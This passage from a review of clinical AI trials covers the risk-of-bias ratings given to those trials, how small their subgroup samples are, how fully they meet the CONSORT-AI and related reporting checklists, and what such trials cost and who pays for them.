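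Reviewers rated only seven of the 31 cardiovascular trials and 16 of Ceccarelli and colleagues' 54 trials at low risk of bias. A common reason was that clinicians or patients knew who had the tool, which is hard to avoid when the tool works by showing them something. The ratings are debatable, as reviewers disagreed about the same trials. Taj and colleagues gave their worst rating to the Taiwanese trial of weak hearts and a middling one to an American trial of a similar tool. Ong and colleagues gave their worst rating to the American trial but not to the Taiwanese one.

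Most registered trials take place at a single site (83% in Maru and colleagues' sample). Published cardiovascular trials more often use several sites (58%), but many are small, with a median of 455 patients. If 15% of the patients in a trial of that size belong to an ethnic minority, each of two equal groups contains about 34 such patients. If one in ten of them has the outcome, there are only three or four events per group, and the trial would probably not detect even a doubling of risk for these patients.

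Most trials don't report the data needed to check whether results differ between patient groups. Only 11 of the 31 cardiovascular trials reported patients' race or ethnicity. Of the 34 device trials, nine reported results for any subgroup, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. Pooling trials could make up for the small number of patients in each group, but only if each trial publishes its results by group.

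### What trial reports leave out

The SPIRIT-AI guideline lists what researchers should include in the protocol they write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI lists what they should include in the report of its results. Both date from 2020 and add items on AI to older checklists for trials of any treatment. The added items cover the software version, the data it needs, what happens when those data are poor or missing, what the software produces, how its output affects care, and how the researchers looked for errors. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is a reporting guideline for the small live pilots that come before a large trial. Its items include who the users were, how they used the system, whether they followed its recommendations, what changed in the software during the study, and what errors and safety problems occurred.

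Reviewers have mostly measured adherence to CONSORT-AI, and their results vary widely. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that trials reported 65% of the AI items overall and protocols reported 68%. The median was 57% in the cardiovascular trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed. The generative AI trials reported about half of the items.

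Part of the spread comes from how strictly each team scored the reports. Ko and colleagues divided each item into questions and gave credit only if a report answered all of them. By that standard, 12% of reports explained how the researchers obtained and selected the input data, while 46% did so at least partly. The columns below are therefore better for comparing items than for comparing fields.

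| What the guidelines ask for | Primary care trials (19) | Primary care protocols (21) | Generative AI reports (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the tool fits into the clinic or hospital | 100% | 95% | 28% |
| Software version | 63% | 52% | 23% |
| How the input data were obtained and selected | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| What happens when input data are poor or missing | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| Who handles the input, and what skill they need | 79% | 67% | 34% |
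| What the tool produces | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| How its output affects decisions | 74% | 100% | 51% |
| Analysis of the tool's errors | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| Whether others can get the tool or its code | 16% | 14% | 42% |

Trial reports most often leave out what happens when data are missing, a serious gap for a tool that runs on live records. The PRECISE team found zeros in place of missing vital signs only because it checked, and readers of most published trials can't tell whether anyone did. A hospital that wants to buy the tool a trial tested also needs to know which version that was. An analysis of errors would show which patients the tool fails, and so where clinicians should distrust it.

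Trial reports usually name the kind of output the algorithm produces, but a report can satisfy that reporting item with just "a risk score". Readers then can't tell where the score appeared, how prominent it was or how many clinicians opened it, and those details may decide whether another hospital gets the same result.

Even a trial that satisfied every CONSORT-AI item could be impossible to repeat, because the guideline has no item for an LLM's standing instructions. Only 20 of the 74 generative AI reports gave them. Ko and colleagues also argue that the items on input data suit scans, whose quality researchers can measure in advance, better than text that a clinician types during a visit. They want an extension of the guideline for generative AI.

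Journals could do more to promote existing reporting guidelines. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials in the 2024 review endorsed or required CONSORT-AI. The nine generative AI reports that cited it covered 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the others, though this may be because researchers who cite a guideline are more careful anyway.

### What trials cost

The reviews do not total the costs of trials, but individual projects give some idea of the staff time and money involved. UCLA's first trial with its random-assignment software took about an hour of staff time per patient, including the installation, which later trials can reuse. Seeking consent for every stay in a trial as large as CONCERN would take thousands of hours. Extra tests are also expensive. The scans in the simulated breast-screening trial cost roughly $300 per participant. A trial that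 takes its outcomes from existing records and has a waiver of consent avoids most of this work and expense.

Whether a tool is worth its price depends on its effect, which is usually the least certain part of the calculation. Running the LLM in the Kenyan clinics cost about $40 per 1,000 patients. At the favourable end of the trial's confidence interval, the tool prevents 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, at about $3 each. At the unfavourable end, it does slight harm. A full calculation would also include the cost of building and maintaining the tool and of every test and treatment its advice leads to, minus any savings, such as on antibiotics.

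Companies have little reason to pay for such studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors value young firms largely by whether the FDA has cleared their product, and that insurers often cover cleared devices without evidence that patients benefit. Most AI devices reach the American market as substantially equivalent to an existing device, a route that does not require a trial of patient outcomes. A trial of a product that is already selling is expensive and might show that the product doesn't work. Academic institutions were the main funders of 14 of the 31 cardiovascular trials, and industry was the main funder of seven.
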